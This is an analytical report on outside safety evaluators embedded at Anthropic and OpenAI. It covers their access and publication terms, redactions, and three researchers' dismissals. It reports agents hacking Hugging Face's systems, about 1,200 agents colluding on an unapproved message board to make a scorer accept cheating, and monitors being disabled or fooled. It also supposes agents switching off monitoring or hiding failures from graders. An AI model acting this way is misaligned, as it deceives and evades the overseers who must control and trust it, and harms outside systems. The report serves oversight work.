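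A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, partly because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had recommended testing the monitors. But it published the results of this test only two weeks later, so the work was probably already under way when it made the recommendation.

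### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff noticed in late May that models they were testing had reached the open internet, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't realize that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the trouble began.

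This is consistent with METR's conclusion in May, which was only that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. But it shows why that condition matters, since a company has to suspect something before it investigates.

After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior. OpenAI announced a narrower outside assessment, of "the model behavior observed during the incident". It would not necessarily cover how OpenAI had trained the models or why its staff hadn't stopped them sooner.

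*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments.

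The investigators had access to the agents' messages and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved and worked together for days to get an automated scorer to accept cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. If three people had each worked eight hours a day for six days and done nothing but read these messages, they would have had

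(3 × 6 × 8 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ 70,000 ≈ 7 seconds

per message, with no time left for the agents' reasoning.

They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' view that manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying about its findings, but were not confident they would have detected such lies. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time, but thinks this will probably change.

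A more ordinary problem was that the model's analysis was "very credulous" and often adopted the rogue agents' own reasoning, Wijk told The Indian Express in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Checking some of the work by hand helps only if the errors are common enough to turn up. If the model had misdescribed 1% of the transcripts and the investigators had checked 100 at random, the chance of finding no errors would have been

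0.99^100 ≈ 37%

In its March review, METR had advised Anthropic to use several models for important reviews and, ideally, to have people check the results. The same advice would have suited this investigation, though giving a competitor's model access to OpenAI's internal records would have raised confidentiality problems.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and, according to The Indian Express, limited it to one week. Greenblatt gives the period as July 7 to 13, but Redwood's web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

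OpenAI described those signs in its own report on August 26, the day the outside investigators published theirs, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account of May and June is complete. Its report covers both months in less depth than the investigators gave to their shorter period.

OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance doesn't cover what the investigators would have found with more time or a broader scope.

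OpenAI says it has slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Mother Jones describes these steps as a response to the incident itself. OpenAI would have had good reason to take them without an outside investigation, so they are weak evidence that the investigators' findings changed its decisions.

### Which objections had consequences

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are better evidence of what disagreements led to, because they list objections before and after revisions. The 2025 figures below are METR's own totals, and the others are counts of the issues in its 2026 reviews.

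| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, earlier draft and published version | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026, February 11 and March 3 reports | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026, original report and expected edits | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The three reviews aren't strictly comparable. Some issues in the published 2025 version were new, and METR decides whether to count related criticisms as one issue or several. The May figures also assume that Anthropic would make the edits METR expected. Still, METR's objections led Anthropic to revise two of the reports and correct its account of how it had trained a model.

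Anthropic was most responsive to objections it could address by correcting a statement, explaining a term or adding information it already had. Objections that required new experiments or a different argument tended to remain unresolved. METR rated evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025, and by March 2026 it was part of METR's main disagreement with the company.

Anthropic later measured and inhibited evaluation awareness more thoroughly in its model Mythos Preview, which was the kind of work METR had recommended. But Anthropic had already tried inhibiting evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, so it might have done the later work without METR's recommendation.

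METR finished each of the three reviews after the models it covered were in public use, so none of the reviews could have delayed the original releases. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, and that gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model. METR has a "critical" rating for issues severe enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion, but it didn't use that rating in any of the reviews.

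The closest case was in May, when METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information from Anthropic, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring enough. Part of that evidence was that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release can't have evidence from public use.

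## What embedded evaluators may see and publish

METR finished its reviews of Anthropic's reports only after the models were in public use. An evaluator working inside a company while it trains a model could raise objections much earlier. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work this way, and by late November the companies had announced arrangements with six organizations. These arrangements differ widely in what an embedded evaluator can see and publish.

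### The September pledges and the talks that followed

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned, meaning how far they pursue their developers' intended aims. Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

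On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also wanted companies to agree on scope and access with assessors before testing, and to be able to protect sensitive information. A company that has to agree to the scope can keep a subject out of an assessment even if it can't edit the report.

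Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would also have shown the company which records interested the evaluators. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

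The fear of leaks had some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

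OpenAI denied that it was seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents a few months earlier, OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, which ran from July 21 to August 11, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

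The exercise gave the two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Someone reading only the summary can't tell how serious the remaining problems might be or how much OpenAI removed.

### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

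In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, trying to make them fail, and assessing whether they behave as intended. When Faculty was named, it and Anthropic were still working out what it could access and how it would report its findings.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which makes it especially important whether Faculty can publish an unfavorable report without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic applies its policy for new evaluators, Faculty will need that approval.

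### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes a company post saying that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to do so.

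METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Lack of customer data could make it harder to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Lack of architectural details could hinder research on model internals, because someone interpreting activations may need to know how the model's parts fit together. The announcement describes access to tools and systems in general terms, so it is unclear whether METR can read or alter activations.

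Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. In the highest tier, where METR is the only evaluator, they also get employee-level access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

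SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterward. For now, the approval requirement is hard to reconcile with the standard SecureBio follows, which bars developers from removing results because they are unfavorable. SecureBio could comply with both if Anthropic withheld approval only to protect confidential information, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has limited itself this way.

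Anthropic itself says that outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. Evaluators in the lowest tier don't have that freedom. Anthropic may have good reason to start cautiously with an organization it doesn't know, but it had already worked with SecureBio on a pilot review of its previous risk report.

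### What Anthropic can redact

Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's earlier reviews and can now require METR to redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Suppose METR concludes that Anthropic's safeguards would probably miss a certain kind of deception, and Anthropic removes two pages of evidence. METR could tell readers that the pages contained its main evidence and that it disagreed with the redaction. But no independent body has been named to decide whether Anthropic should restore the pages.

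It isn't entirely clear which categories of information Anthropic can redact. CNA gives customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as examples. But Anthropic also withholds all three from METR, so redacting them would mostly remove material that METR had received by accident. Anthropic says it can't publicly share some safety information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. If the categories include those details, Anthropic could redact much of the evidence in an assessment of how it trains its models.

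The six METR staff also have to choose what to examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell points out that employee-level access means having as many documents to read as an employee does, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. This is a good reason not to treat METR's work as a complete audit of Anthropic. A small team can still investigate a few important risks thoroughly, especially if it chooses them itself.

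### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use and are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

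Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not make models attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and behavior the monitors flagged. Apollo will also have tools and computing power for its own tests. That is far more than evaluators usually receive. The list doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, though the "tools" might include them. Apollo had called both part of the minimum that evaluators need.

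Even with good records, Apollo will find it hard to establish that something never happened. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran ten million agent sessions, and Apollo examined 10,000 of them at random without finding an attempt at subversion. Apollo could then say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. But that would still allow for up to

10,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 3,000

sessions with an attempt, even if Apollo would have recognized every one it saw. Apollo can improve its chances by starting with sessions that OpenAI's monitors flagged, though this won't help with attempts that the monitors missed.

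Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones.

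Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training. It will have access to selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, and researchers who can explain them. But thezvi reports that Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a public model but missed deception in an internal one, readers might learn only about the result for the public model.

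The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions.

Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find the causes of undesired behavior and improve alignment. This could be a significant change, because in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model, though OpenAI says the work is primarily for its own researchers. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns as the work progresses, but it's unclear who will decide which findings to publish. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

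The evaluator with the most obvious access to model internals therefore has the least clearly defined duty to inform the public. Goodfire may well help OpenAI fix problems, which would be valuable. But improving a training run is a different job from telling the public whether the company's safety claims are correct.

### A finding that Apollo might not be able to publish

One of Apollo's conditions is that it cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

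Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that an agent once switched off its monitoring for an afternoon, and that the team restarted the monitor without filing a report. The incident is directly relevant to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo asks for the logs, but OpenAI has already deleted them on its normal schedule, and it declines Apollo's follow-up request for an attestation.

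Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to information relevant to this claim, but not that an agent had switched off its monitoring. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI was hiding an incident, considered the details confidential or thought the researcher was mistaken.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember events or repeat rumors. Journalists often handle this by reporting a claim as unconfirmed and including the company's reply, but Apollo's terms don't seem to allow that approach. Apollo could presumably still refuse to endorse OpenAI's claim, but it couldn't tell readers its most important reason.

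The rule will matter most for findings about how people behaved. If a manager pressed a team to skip a test or ignore an alarm, there may be no document to prove it, and testing the model would not reveal it.

Apollo may also have trouble hearing about such things. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to describe a problem without OpenAI finding out could not safely go to Apollo.

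OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. This could work well for technical questions, but it offers less protection to an employee whose account would embarrass the person deciding whether to confirm it.

### What METR asked for

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models. METR envisioned a broad survey of misalignment and the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. It also wanted to analyze internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Ideally, its researchers would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Reuters reports that on October 14, METR also called on developers to allow private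 interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

At OpenAI, METR will assess misaligned behavior in a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning. METR can sample versions of the model saved during this run, read records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and examine what the monitors caught. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

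Within the run, METR has real control over its methods: it can set its own priorities, design experiments and change them as it learns more. The run is a sensible choice because a model trained on rewards can learn to get them by cheating. For example, METR might find that the model had learned to hide failed steps from the software that grades it. METR could then compare saved versions of the model to find out when this behavior began.

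METR would need records of internal use to learn whether the same model had also hidden failures from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI has announced access to the records of the training run for this assessment. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

METR's position is much stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because it can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, not just of a single run. METR's skill or trustworthiness can't explain the difference in terms, since both companies are dealing with the same organization. Anthropic has worked with METR on reviews for longer, but OpenAI had also let METR test its monitors and investigate the Hugging Face incident.

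### The agreements compared

The table marks terms as unknown where the announcements and news reports leave them open.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Duration | Contact with staff | Unreleased models | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic must approve publication |
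| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unknown | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with three exceptions | Likely under employee-level access, but details unknown | No veto; redactions in set categories, on which METR may comment |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one training run; second assessment not yet settled | Unknown | Unknown | Saved versions from that run | Unknown |
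| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Selected models and saved versions | Two reports; redaction of confidential information; attestation rule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests run after the main phase of training | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Approved researchers | Selected models | No public results on internal-only models; other terms unknown |
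| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs, alignment | Unknown | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits unknown | Access to internal models; details unknown | Will publish some findings; redaction terms unknown |

Five of the seven arrangements have no known duration, which leaves open how soon the evaluator will need the company's permission to continue.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

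While it was negotiating these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said on October 1 that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Free Press Journal, relaying the Wall Street Journal's original report, writes that the company accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organization, among other things.

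The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this was the real reason he was fired.

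Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

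OpenAI responded on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing their contracts.

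Neither side has published evidence that establishes what information the three researchers shared, who received it, whether sharing it broke a clear rule, or whether their safety concerns influenced the decision. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason that it can't discuss without violating the researchers' privacy, or they may be right that the company punished them for work it had asked them to do.

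The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know which conversations got the three fired has a reason to say less to Apollo or METR. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### What evaluators have published since

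METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research and development on November 5. As of November 23, METR's list of publications contained nothing from OpenAI's new agreements, which were then a week old.

The METR findings that attracted the most attention concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Progress that once took a year would therefore take

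12 months ÷ 2 = 6 months

or somewhere between about 4 and 9 months across the range. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research on AI. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

That last conclusion has large implications, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR told readers that the published version was missing some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, but this doesn't help a reader who suspects that METR overlooked a bottleneck.

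It isn't clear that METR did this work under the October agreement. Ajeya Cotra of METR described it as a "deep-access investigation" that colleagues had been working on for the previous few months, so it may have begun under earlier terms. If the October terms applied, the redactions suggest Anthropic's categories cover more than customer data, legal advice and architecture.

The findings influenced people even in redacted form. thezvi reports that many now expect AI systems that can build their successors to arrive sooner. Cotra concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can publish the finding, but the policy is Anthropic's, so whether Cotra's claim counts depends on whether the company has to respond to it.

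Evaluators also hold back for reasons other than contracts. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that they had tried not to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it had offered companies a "silent exit option", METR similarly disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

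Omitting weak claims is normally good practice, unless an evaluator holds criticism to a higher standard than praise. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". That remains true even when they have a right to publish.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators much more than they had before. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days altogether. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, with about 87 working days each, they will have

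6 × 87 = 522 working days

or 29 times as many. Time mattered in the earlier investigation, because the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

The assessors are also credible organizations, and several of them will study models before release. thezvi criticizes the agreements but welcomes them, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to sign. ITPro sees more political pressure behind them, since OpenAI links them to its White House Accord commitments. California also sued the company that week, alleging about 80 loss-of-control incidents. Evaluators can use the access whatever OpenAI's motive. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

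Altman promised employee-like access, but the agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor with a fixed list of documents and contacts has to know what to request, whereas an employee can overhear a worry, search for its cause and ask a colleague about it.

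OpenAI could reasonably withhold some messages because they may contain trade secrets or private information. That would justify exceptions like those Anthropic made for METR, but the remaining access still wouldn't be like an employee's. OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of standards explains why the details took time to negotiate, but it is a weaker excuse for missing a standard that OpenAI's chief executive had set two months earlier.

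Balesni's account suggests that people inside OpenAI saw the same gap. In the week he lost his job, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already made a public commitment. He says nobody had a good answer. Balesni has an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point.

The largest omission is a check on whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which thezvi points out is missing from all four of its assessments. Amodei wanted evaluators to verify that a company follows such commitments, and Altman had pledged to do the same. Apollo could find that a model is capable of subversion without learning whether managers had ignored a rule that should have kept it out of internal use. Transluce's work planned for 2027 would come closer, since it would examine how test results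 inform release decisions, but so far the two sides have only stated their intention to do it.
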